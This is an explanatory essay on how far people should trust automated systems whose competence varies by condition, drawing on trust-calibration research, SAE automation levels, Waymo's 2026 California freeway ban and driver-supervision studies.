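# How far to trust automated systems whose competence is proven in some conditions and not in others

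## What does it mean to trust a machine to the right degree?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, which studies how people and machines work together. It grew in the 1980s, when computers began to advise people on decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. The central difficulty, then and now, is that an automated system can do a job better than people in some conditions and worse in others, so people go wrong if they accept it everywhere or refuse it everywhere.

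Waymo's driverless taxis are a current example, carrying passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas. By the company's own figures, they have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, over miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to driverless fleets, barred the cars from every freeway in the state. Some had driven into active construction zones, and the agency called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The service continued on city streets, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) still described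 the cars as relatively safe.

Both judgements can be right, because the same fleet left the freeways and kept working in the city, and only the conditions differ. The question "Are these cars safe?" is therefore too general to guide a rider or a regulator.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that gave the field much of its vocabulary, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. The agent may be a machine or another person. Someone who has nothing at stake, or who knows exactly what the machine will do, doesn't need to trust it. Trust is distinct from reliance, which is the behavior of letting the system act or accepting its output without checking it.

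Lee and See borrowed from social psychology the idea that beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. After watching her car hold its lane for a month, a driver believes that it can (a belief), feels comfortable with it (trust, an attitude), plans to use the feature on the way home (an intention) and switches it on (reliance, a behaviour). Other factors can keep trust from determining reliance. She may trust the feature but leave it off because the stretch of open road is too short to bother. A tired driver with passengers quarrelling in the back seat may distrust it and switch it on anyway. A person who is confident in his own driving will tend to keep the wheel unless he has even more confidence in the machine. Lee and See cite one study in which people neglected automated aids more than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated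 aids.

People's trust in driverless cars is an attitude, and it has to be measured separately from their reliance on the cars, such as how many rides they take. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and frequent confusion between it and appropriate reliance. The review describes an early study that defined the calibration of trust as a relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability, which leaves out the user's attitude.

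"Trust" and "reliance" don't quite describe the position of people outside the car. A construction worker on a closed lane of US Route 101 is vulnerable to a driverless taxi without having chosen to trust it or rely on it. A regulator that issues a permit relies on the machine on that worker's behalf. This is one reason the right degree of trust cannot be left to passengers.

### Misuse and disuse

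In 1997, the psychologist Parasuraman and the Honeywell engineer Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which a person relies on automation beyond its competence, stops monitoring it properly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the automation, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

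Lee and See use "misuse" to describe people breaking a system's assumptions without meaning to. Their examples come from ships, aircraft and factories. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The effects of disuse are less dramatic. Operators in some paper mills rejected their automatic controllers, so the mills lost some of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

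Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms. Suppose a collision warning catches every real hazard and sounds by mistake on only 1% of harmless approaches. If one approach in 10,000 is a real hazard, the driver hears roughly 100 false warnings for each true one. A designer who looked only at the 1% would think the device excellent, but the driver, who hears almost nothing but false warnings, reasonably turns it off.

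Misuse and disuse of automation need not involve trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats both as bad choices between automatic and manual control, and lists among their causes that people fail to notice they have a choice, or misjudge what each option is worth.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Where trust is the cause, Lee and See offer a way of saying how it fails to fit the machine.

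Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. A driver who is sure that her car will keep its lane on a snow-covered road, when its cameras cannot find the lines, trusts it too much and is likely to misuse it. A passenger who refuses a driverless taxi on a quiet, dry street where it has an excellent record trusts it too little. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, though this can conflict with the aim of selling cars.

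Resolution is how much trust changes when a system's competence changes. Suppose a rider rates her trust in a self-driving car at eight out of ten on a clear afternoon and seven in thick fog, although the car makes twenty times as many errors in fog. Her trust is lower in fog, as it should be, but only slightly. Lee and See describe such low resolution as a wide range of capability mapped onto a narrow range of trust.

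Specificity has two forms. Functional specificity means that trust differs between a system's parts or functions. A driver might trust the car's speed control but not its steering, or trust it with traffic lights but not with a police officer's hand signals. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the system's competence from one moment or situation to another. For example, a driver's trust falls when orange cones come into view and recovers once the car has passed them. A person whose trust reflects only the system's long-run record has low temporal specificity. He may know that record better than anyone else in the car and still misjudge how well the system will handle the next half mile.

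### What the makers designed for, and who has to watch

Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for (roads, speeds, weather, hours, places) its operational design domain. The standard definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Another is a system that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there is no construction. A real domain can be much larger. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that on November 21, 2025, the DMV had approved an expanded domain that included San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state.

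A design domain describes the conditions a system's makers intended it to handle, which is not evidence that it can handle them. Before the November order, Waymo offered rides on roads that included Californian freeways. A company may design a system for one set of conditions, show that it works in another, and be legally allowed to operate it in a third. Much of the trouble arises where these sets don't overlap.

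J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, according to the role left for a person.

| Level | SAE International's name | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with help in steering or speed, and keep watching |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervise steering and speed, and be ready to take over |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over when the system asks |
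| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within the operational design domain |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing |

The line that matters most for trust falls between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, partial automation, features steer and control speed while a human watches the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry guide, says the driver must be prepared to take control at any time. At Levels 3 and 4, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within set conditions without a human watching the road. At Level 3 someone must still take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 the people inside are passengers, and the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong.

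*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, explains that the levels apply to features, not cars. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1 and a traffic-jam feature at Level 3, so the person's duties can change several times in a single trip. The person's behaviour does not change a feature's level. Under J3016, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. Reading a phone while using a Level 2 feature is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and does not make the feature Level 3.

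Much of this may not reach the public. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that J3016 remains the prevalent scheme but that its terms do not match what its audiences understand. They also thought a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise.

The level of automation determines who has to judge the conditions. With partial automation, the driver must judge them continuously, and her trust must adjust from moment to moment as the system's capability changes. A passenger in a driverless taxi judges them once, when deciding whether to get in. After that, J3016 makes the system responsible for determining when fading lane lines or bad weather require a fallback.

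### Deciding condition by condition

How far a person relies on a machine should depend on the evidence for each condition separately. They should use the machine in any condition where it makes fewer errors than the alternative, regardless of which makes fewer errors overall.

A machine drives in two conditions. Condition A covers 95% of trips, and the machine errs on 0.1% of those trips. Condition B covers the other 5%, and the machine errs on 5% of those. A human driver errs on 0.4% of trips in either condition.

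| Who drives | Errors in A | Errors in B | All errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human on every trip | 380 | 20 | 400 | 0.4% |
| Machine on every trip | 95 | 250 | 345 | 0.345% |
| Machine in A, human in B | 95 | 20 | 115 | 0.115% |
| Machine in A, human in B, but the user recognises B only half the time | 95 | 135 | 230 | 0.23% |

If the machine drove every trip, it would make 14% fewer errors than human drivers, and its maker could truthfully advertise that. Yet in condition B, which accounts for one trip in twenty, its error rate is more than twelve times a person's, and those trips produce 250 of its 345 errors. A user who has studied the record and believes that the machine errs on 0.345% of trips is right about the average, but that estimate is too low for trips in condition B and too high for all others.

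An average also depends on the mix of trips. If condition B grew from 5% of trips to a little over 6%, the machine would no longer outperform the human. At 10%, it would err on 0.59% of trips, about 1.5 times the human rate, even though its software had not changed. A good record in one city or on one kind of road may therefore not hold for a service that meets the hard condition more often.

Dividing the work by condition cuts errors by two thirds, from 345 to 115, but only for a user who can tell A from B. One who recognises B half the time gets half the benefit. Mistakes in the other direction cost something as well, because each A trip handed needlessly to the human raises the chance of an error. Write *h* for the share of B trips that the user recognises and *f* for the share of A trips that he mistakes for B. Errors per 100,000 trips are then

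345 − 230*h* + 285*f*.

A user who decides by tossing a coin (*h* and *f* both one half) ends up with about 373 errors, more than if they had left the machine on throughout. How much a user gains from graded trust depends on how well they can tell which condition they are in.

The formula implies that a crude boundary that users always recognise may lead to fewer errors than a precise one that they often miss. Suppose that the user cannot pick out B reliably but can always recognise a larger category that contains all of B and a tenth of A. Keeping the machine out of that whole category gives 143 or 144 errors, against 230 for the finer rule that the user follows only half the time. Similar reasoning may explain why California barred Waymo from all freeways and not just from construction zones, since a work zone can appear on any freeway overnight and the cars had failed to keep out of some.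 According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must show that its vehicles can both detect such situations and respond to them. A car that detects a closure it cannot handle can still stop or ask for help, but a car that does not see the cones cannot use its skill at driving through them.

The example assumes that the human errs on 0.4% of trips in B however control passes to him. A driver who takes over late and distracted may do much worse, which would make dividing the driving between human and machine less beneficial than the example suggests. The example also counts all errors equally. An error at freeway speed among pedestrians is likely to do more harm than a scraped bumper in town, and giving it more weight would strengthen the case against using the machine in B.

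### When competence in the hard condition is unknown

So far we have assumed the user knows that the machine performs poorly in B. Often nobody knows the error rate in B, because the machine has seldom operated in that condition or because its makers have not separated those trips in the record.

The average is then even less useful. If the machine errs on 0.1% of trips in A, it will beat the human overall as long as its error rate in B stays below about 6.1%. But using it in B makes sense only if that rate is below 0.4%. Between those figures, the machine does better than the human overall, but using it in B is a mistake. A short record without errors doesn't settle the matter either. About 50 of the machine's first 1,000 trips will be in B, and if its true error rate there is 1%, two and a half times the human's, it still has about a 60% chance of making no errors there.

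If nobody knows how well the machine performs in B, the right choice for the next trip is usually the same as if it were known to perform poorly, which is to keep it out. Suppose its error rate in B is either 0.1%, as in A, or 5%, as in the example, and nobody can say which. To minimize expected errors, a person should hand it the B trips only if he is at least 94% sure that the rate is 0.1%. Even a fairly strong opinion is not enough, because a bad machine would add far more errors than a good one would prevent.

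If a machine is known to be poor, more trials of the same software will mostly confirm it, so the machine has to be changed. If its competence is unknown, trials are needed, because a permanent refusal could lead to disuse of a system that was good all along. Lee and See describe how this can happen with individual users. People do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. The problem is worse for automation that acts than for automation that advises, because a person can compare advice with his own judgement without following it, but can watch a controller work only after putting it in control.

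Other kinds of evidence can fill part of the gap. Lee and See say trust can rest on information about a system's performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers made it for). In an unfamiliar condition the system has no past performance, so trust has to rest on an argument from how it works or from its operational design domain. Such arguments can be good, but a company has them before its first trip in any new condition, including conditions in which the system later fails.

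The solution is to let the machine operate in the unproven condition while someone else is responsible for safety. After the November order, Waymo stopped selling freeway rides in every market but continued its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests produce evidence about the machine, but their safety depends on the specialist, who, like any driver using partial automation, has to keep watching a system that usually needs no help.

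## How well do people match their reliance to what a machine can do?

People mostly adjust their reliance in the right direction based on what they have seen a machine do. But in several experiments they overreacted to failures they had watched and underreacted to failures they had only heard about. They also applied what they had learned about one part of a system, or in one condition, to other parts or conditions where it did not hold. The evidence comes from laboratory tasks, a test track and a few cars that volunteers drove for a month, and some of it is weaker than the headlines suggest.

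### Learning from failures

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated process plants. In separate studies, Lee and Moray and Muir and Moray had people run these plants, leaving work to automatic controllers or doing it by hand. Lee and See concluded from this research that trust can be measured consistently, and that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not. Mehrotra and colleagues note that Lee and Moray's 1994 work covered self-confidence as well as trust. If an operator switches to manual control, an experimenter therefore cannot tell from that alone whether he distrusts the controller or has more confidence in his own ability.

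Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, reported three studies of how people respond to an automated aid's mistakes. Participants looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill and said, with the aid's help, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

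An explanation of a machine's errors can be a good reason to rely on it again. If a user learns that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers, she can check its answers on slides with heavy shadow and rely on it more for the others. But knowing why the aid errs does not tell her how often it errs, and it may still be wrong too often to use. An explanation can also make errors seem excusable without making them easier to predict.

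Telling people a system's false-alarm rate can reassure them in much the same way. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with an automated target-recognition system in which participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the system more than those who did not. Whether the rate was high or low made no difference to their trust. This may have been reasonable, because the experimenters kept the system's overall accuracy the same. At the same accuracy, a system that sounds more false alarms misses fewer targets, so the user should trust its alarms less and its silences more. A single rating of trust in the system cannot show whether participants understood this.

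### When distrust spreads

A failure in one part of a system can also lower trust in the parts that work. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. If it fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated features. In Lee and See's terms, system-wide trust has low functional specificity.

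In a 2010 experiment by Keller and Rice, participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while checking two gauges for faults. Automated aids gave advice, which participants could ignore, and were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) recount in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that one unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one. The sample was small and came from a single university, and with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels therefore repeated the test with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids, and Geels-Blair and colleagues used eight gauges, with a single aid that was right 70% of the time. Distrust still spread, and in the eight-gauge experiment it spread more after false alarms than after misses.

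Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the aircraft's automation, including the autopilot, flaps and landing gear. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and those who read that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was nearly full reported less trust in features such as the cruise control and antilock brakes. People who said they felt negative when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. Age, gender, income and knowledge of automation did not predict the loss, but only about 50 people in the flight study and 60 in the car study read about a failure, too few to rule out modest effects.

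Rice and colleagues call the spread of distrust robust, but their surveys are weaker evidence for it than the gauge experiments. Their main statistical test pools the failed device, the oxygen masks, with the four sound ones, so a steep fall in trust in the masks could account for much of the result. Participants also lost more trust in some devices than in others, so they did not treat the aircraft as a single system. They were only imagining a failure, and had no decision to make afterwards.

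Whether such distrust is a mistake depends on what caused the failure. Suppose that one rental car in ten comes from a careless depot, where each device has a 20% chance of being faulty, compared with 1% elsewhere. Before the trip, the chance that the brakes are faulty is 2.9%. If the fuel light turns out to be broken, the chance that the car came from the careless depot rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance of faulty brakes rises to about 14%, so the driver is right to trust the brakes less. But if the fuel light failed because of a worn sensor that nothing else in the car uses, the chance of faulty brakes is still 2.9%, and she has no reason to trust them less.

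The people in the surveys knew nothing about the other devices, so it was reasonable to extend some distrust to those devices. Doing so is harder to justify in the gauge experiments, where each aid built up its own track record.

The same reasoning applies to driverless cars that run the same software. They share its faults, so if one enters a closed lane because it misreads the cones, the others will probably misread similar cones elsewhere. A regulator who restricts all of them after a few such incidents is not showing the gauge effect. The incidents are much weaker evidence of how the cars behave on a city street without cones, unless the cause is something the cars use everywhere, such as a faulty camera.

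Some people do distinguish between the conditions in which a system works well and those in which it doesn't. *Understanding Is Key* describes railway signallers who work with ARS, a system that sets routes for trains automatically. They all agreed that it performs well when trains are running normally, and they strongly disagreed that it works well when the service is disrupted. Their overall trust was neutral, a figure that would have hidden this difference. The paper suggests that signallers may build up a set of situations in which they trust ARS, and take manual control or restrain it in the rest. Signallers have an advantage over drivers of partly automated cars because a disruption is usually obvious to them before the system has to deal with it. Even when they match their reliance to the conditions, their work isn't easy, because the automation helps least when they have the most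 to do.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The slides and gauges gave people plenty of errors to learn from. A driver using partial automation may go months without seeing a serious error, but her job is to catch it when it comes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied how well drivers do this in three test-track experiments with 106 people. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the reactions of 76 of them second by second.

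Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The Volvo appeared to drive itself, although a person in the back seat was in control. The experimenters had told participants to supervise it throughout, and had given examples of what the automation could not handle, including objects in the lane. After 30 minutes the cars came over a crest, from which the participant could glimpse an obstacle 11 seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The car in front then hid the obstacle again until it swerved out of the lane, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach the obstacle. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

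Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, even though all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Holding the wheel did not help either. The experimenters required 30 drivers to keep their hands on it, and 9 of these (30%) crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%).

The drivers who crashed differed more clearly from the others in what they expected. Almost all of them (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the experimenters had told them it would not. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the obstacle, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching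 it, compared with 1.9 seconds for a low-trust driver, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Nearly half of the drivers who crashed never steered.

Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expect to see. An object ahead grows in the driver's view as the car approaches. Someone driving by hand acts when it grows faster than it should, but someone who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth before concluding that something is wrong. They cite an earlier study in which drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who did not expect the car to slow down.

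High trust does not fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Attention earlier in the drive seems to have mattered too, as 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. Drivers also reported their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may explain the crash by saying that he trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. Still, the crashes are hard to explain without some mistaken expectation, because the drivers were watching the obstacle as they approached it.

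The automation met no obstacle in the half hour before the crash, so the drivers had no evidence from that time that it could handle one. A much longer drive without a failure would have added little evidence. Suppose a certain hazard turns up on one trip in 2,000, and a driver makes 500 trips a year. Even if the car always fails to handle the hazard, about 78% of such drivers will see no failure in the first year because they won't meet it. A driver who starts the year thinking it equally likely that the car can or cannot cope should be only 56% confident that it can after 500 trips without a failure. After four years without one, she should be 73% confident.

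Those 500 trips are excellent evidence about ordinary driving. A car that failed on one ordinary trip in a hundred would have less than a 1% chance of completing them all without a failure. The driver is right to become confident that the car will hold its lane on her commute, but she would be wrong to assume from those trips that it will brake for a stationary car in the lane. Each time she brakes early for something ahead, she loses a chance to find out whether the car would have braked.

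### Does attention fade with use?

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) examined what happens once a driver is used to the system, which half an hour on a test track cannot show. Their paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, reports a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and MIT. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a partial automation feature that also kept it in the middle of its lane. The researchers recorded how often the drivers handled electronics, such as a phone, or took both hands off the wheel.

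IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, at first, drivers showed little or no difference in disengagement between driving with automation and driving by hand. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. Reagan told reporters that they had also become over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Volunteers using cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

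In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) then analysed 29 drivers, including the original ten, on highways and similar roads. The table shows the share of time that drivers were busy with a phone, the car's controls, food, grooming or another task that occupies the eyes and hands. For partial automation, it also shows how many hours of driving each percentage is based on.

| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Partial automation, weeks 1–2 | Partial automation, weeks 3–4 |
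|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 (10 people) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% of 1.6 hours | 18.8% of 1.0 hours |
| 2017–18 (10 people) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% of 2.4 hours | 24.7% of 0.6 hours |
| 2018–19 (9 people) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% of 18.0 hours | 33.7% of 7.9 hours |

The drivers of 2016–17 and 2017–18 were less distracted with the automation than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the last two. They seem to have been wary of an unfamiliar system at first and to have become less so as trips passed without trouble. But these 20 people used partial automation for a total of only about 1.6 hours in the last two weeks, so a few long meals or phone sessions could have changed the percentages considerably. The dramatic figure for hands off the wheel also rests on very little driving. In the 2024 analysis, the drivers of 2016–17 had both hands off for 6.2% of their last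 hour or so with the automation, which is about four minutes, and the drivers of 2017–18 almost never let go.

The 2018–19 drivers used the system far more, and they were distracted about a third of the time from the start. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the published version of the study, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that these drivers lost focus sooner because they spent so much time in conditions where the system performs well. That is plausible, but their cars also had newer software, and the researchers had stressed the automation's benefits when introducing it to them, whereas earlier drivers had heard more about its limits. Nine drivers are too few to separate these explanations.

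The newer data therefore support the finding that people attend less to the road with partial automation than when driving by hand. They give weaker support to the claim that inattention grows steadily with use, since the heaviest users showed no such growth over their four weeks.

Like the test-track results, the driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* showed that drivers could see a hazard in good time and still respond late. Drivers using hands-off partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than they did in manual driving, when most of them acted ahead of the hazard, and they had less time left before a collision. The automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked. The researchers found a significant difference for one type of pedestrian event but suspected that it was due to chance.

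### When an update moves the errors

In June 2017, while the research was going on, a dealer installed an update in the field trial's Volvos during routine maintenance, with little explanation of what it did. A researcher who knew the old version found that the automated steering now stayed on more continuously in curves, in tunnels and past exits, where it used to drop out. An owner who had learned the old limits would have had to work out the new ones for herself. Each volunteer drove only one version, so the trial cannot show how an update affects such a driver.

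Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in the laboratory in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a version of the same work, describes the experiment. Workers sorted objects into defective and sound with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose a "compute" option, which always gave the right answer but took time they could have spent otherwise. To do well, they had to learn where Marvin went wrong and use "compute" there.

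The experimenters then updated Marvin to make it more accurate. When the new version's errors fitted the pattern workers had already learned, the team did better. When the errors followed a different pattern, the team did worse than with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate.

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team of AI and user less accurate. Suppose an AI judges 100 parts and gets only the 20 red ones wrong. A user who notices this checks every red part herself, and the team makes no errors. An update then fixes the AI's errors on red parts but makes it wrong on 10 blue ones, raising its accuracy from 80% to 90%. The user keeps checking the red parts, which no longer need it, and accepts the AI's answers on the blue ones, so the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. If the update had instead fixed half the errors on red parts and changed nothing else, the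 AI would still have reached 90%, and the user's checks would have caught every remaining error.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible when it fits the user's experience in this way. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that current learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

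The workers had a simple task and saw Marvin's errors often enough to relearn when to expect them. A driver whose car fails once in 2,000 trips would take far longer to discover that the failures now happened in different conditions, and might discover it in a crash. Even a compatible update, one that only removes errors, has a drawback for her. Her old precautions remain safe, but she gets fewer reminders to take them. Victor and colleagues describe this as an irony of automation, in which drivers pay less attention and become less able to take over as the system improves.

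### Is calibration too narrow a goal?

In all these experiments, the machine stays the same apart from occasional updates. Chiou and Lee (2023) objected that calibrating trust to such a machine is too narrow a goal. Their objection carries some weight because Lee co-wrote the 2004 review that made calibration central to the field. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes Chiou and Lee's model as accounting for how collaborative technology has become over twenty years. When a person and a machine share a task, the machine can also adjust to the person, so a researcher who looks only at whether the person's trust is accurate will miss part of what makes them work well together.

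A person who correctly distrusts a useless machine is perfectly calibrated but gains nothing from the machine. Similarly, the signallers seem to know when ARS performs badly, but knowing this does not reduce their workload during a disruption.

Someone still has to decide when to let a more responsive machine act. A driver three seconds from an obstacle has no time to work out a better partnership with the car, and what she does depends on whether she already expects it to brake. Responsiveness can also make calibration harder, since a machine that keeps adjusting to its user may keep changing where it makes errors, as Marvin's update did. Calibration remains necessary wherever the person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, though Chiou and Lee are right that it is not enough to make a person and a machine work well together.

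Researchers have rarely measured directly how well people's reliance matches a machine's capability. In most of the studies, they measured whether trust or reliance went up or down, not how far it was from the level the machine's capability justified. Goroza and colleagues plan to test this with about 100 people in a sorting game. Players will decide what share of the work to give to a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces, so the experimenters can compare the share a player hands over with the share the robot can handle. As far as Goroza and colleagues know, nobody has yet compared trust, reliance and capability on scales of this kind.

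## What helps people rely on a machine only where it is competent?

Designers can try to improve people's judgement of a machine, or they can design it so that less depends on that judgement. Briefings, displays and prompts have each helped people rely on machines more appropriately in at least one experiment, but they usually also demanded more effort or led people to intervene needlessly. Researchers have mostly tested these methods under artificial conditions. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on such methods and found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies.

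Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish static remedies, which give every user the same information, from adaptive ones, which respond to signs that a particular user is relying on the machine too much or too little. They also separate information about a machine's capabilities, such as how often it is right, from information about how it reaches an answer. A person who learns only how it reaches an answer has to infer how well it performs, and some people will do this better than others.

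### Telling users the limits in advance

The simplest static remedy is to tell people, before they use a machine, what it cannot do. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, call this "informed safety" and tested it in a driving simulator at the University of Warwick. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car, holding an emergency stop button, while it drove around the campus for about ten minutes. The car met five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction and a traffic light that was hard to detect in fog. It could handle only one of the hazards for 21 participants, and four for another 12.

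Participants earned a point for every second the car drove itself. They won 200 points for stopping it when it would have failed, lost 200 for stopping it needlessly and lost 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the run. Before the second run, an experimenter read them a script about the car's weaknesses and the reasons for them, so that they could work out where else the car might fail. In one script, the supplier had saved money by fitting a single low-quality camera, and such cameras struggle in rain, snow and fog.

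| Average per participant | Weak car, before briefing | Weak car, after briefing | Strong car, before briefing | Strong car, after briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| Crashes | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Needless stops | 0.48 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |

All 21 people with the weak car crashed in the first run, and only eight did in the second. The briefing probably helped, but experience may have helped too, because the second run repeated the kinds of hazard they had just faced. A control group rode once in each car without a briefing, so nobody tried the weak car twice without one. With the strong car, the changes in crashes and needless stops were small enough to be due to chance.

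Needless stops of the weak car rose more than fivefold. Part of the increase may reflect longer runs, since everyone's first run had ended in a crash. The scoring also rewarded caution, because pressing the button raised the expected score whenever the car's chance of failing was above about 2%, ignoring the points for time. On a real road, a needless emergency stop can itself cause a crash.

After the briefing, people trusted the weak car almost as much as the strong one, although it could handle only a quarter as many hazards. Their high ratings of the weak car may be reasonable rather than a sign of poor resolution, because the experimenters had told participants that trusting the system meant believing that "it does what it says on the box". Once people have heard that the camera fails in fog, a car that fails in fog is performing as described. The ratings therefore can't establish whether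 the briefing calibrated trust or merely raised it.

Knowing the limits was also not enough for people to know when to act. Most crashes in the study came from stopping too late, and some participants complained that the car gave no warnings.

Many drivers on the Volvo test track got a similar briefing and still expected the car to deal with an obstacle. One likely reason is that they had just sat through half an hour without a failure, whereas the Warwick participants with the weak car had just crashed it. Car buyers are more like the Volvo drivers, if they are briefed at all. Khastgir and colleagues noted that users don't read manuals and that dealers rarely explain a system's limits well. They suggested virtual tours at the dealership or short videos, but had not tested either.

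### Showing uncertainty during the drive

A display that shows how well the automation is performing can help a driver who has forgotten the briefing. In a simulator study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), the instrument panel showed the car's uncertainty on a seven-bar scale while snow affected how well the car could detect its surroundings. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars spent longer on other tasks than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. Good calibration should make this possible, since a driver who knows when she is needed can safely do more at other times.

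Kunze and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with 34 drivers. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph through fog of varying thickness while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. One group saw an animated heart on the instrument panel, which beat faster as visibility fell, from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. At the end, in thick fog, the car signalled the driver to take over when it was seven seconds away from a stopped vehicle.

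Drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened. The other group's trust did not change, although they could see the fog just as well through the windscreen. Drivers seem to have learned from the display that fog was a problem for the car. In the thickest fog, drivers with the display shifted about a fifth of their viewing time away from the tablet, mostly to the road. They then took over more safely. At the closest point they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, and they swerved less sharply.

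The display took effort to use. Drivers disliked having to keep checking it, and they completed fewer searches on the tablet even in clear air. Shortly before the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the heart instead of the road. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can follow from the corner of the eye.

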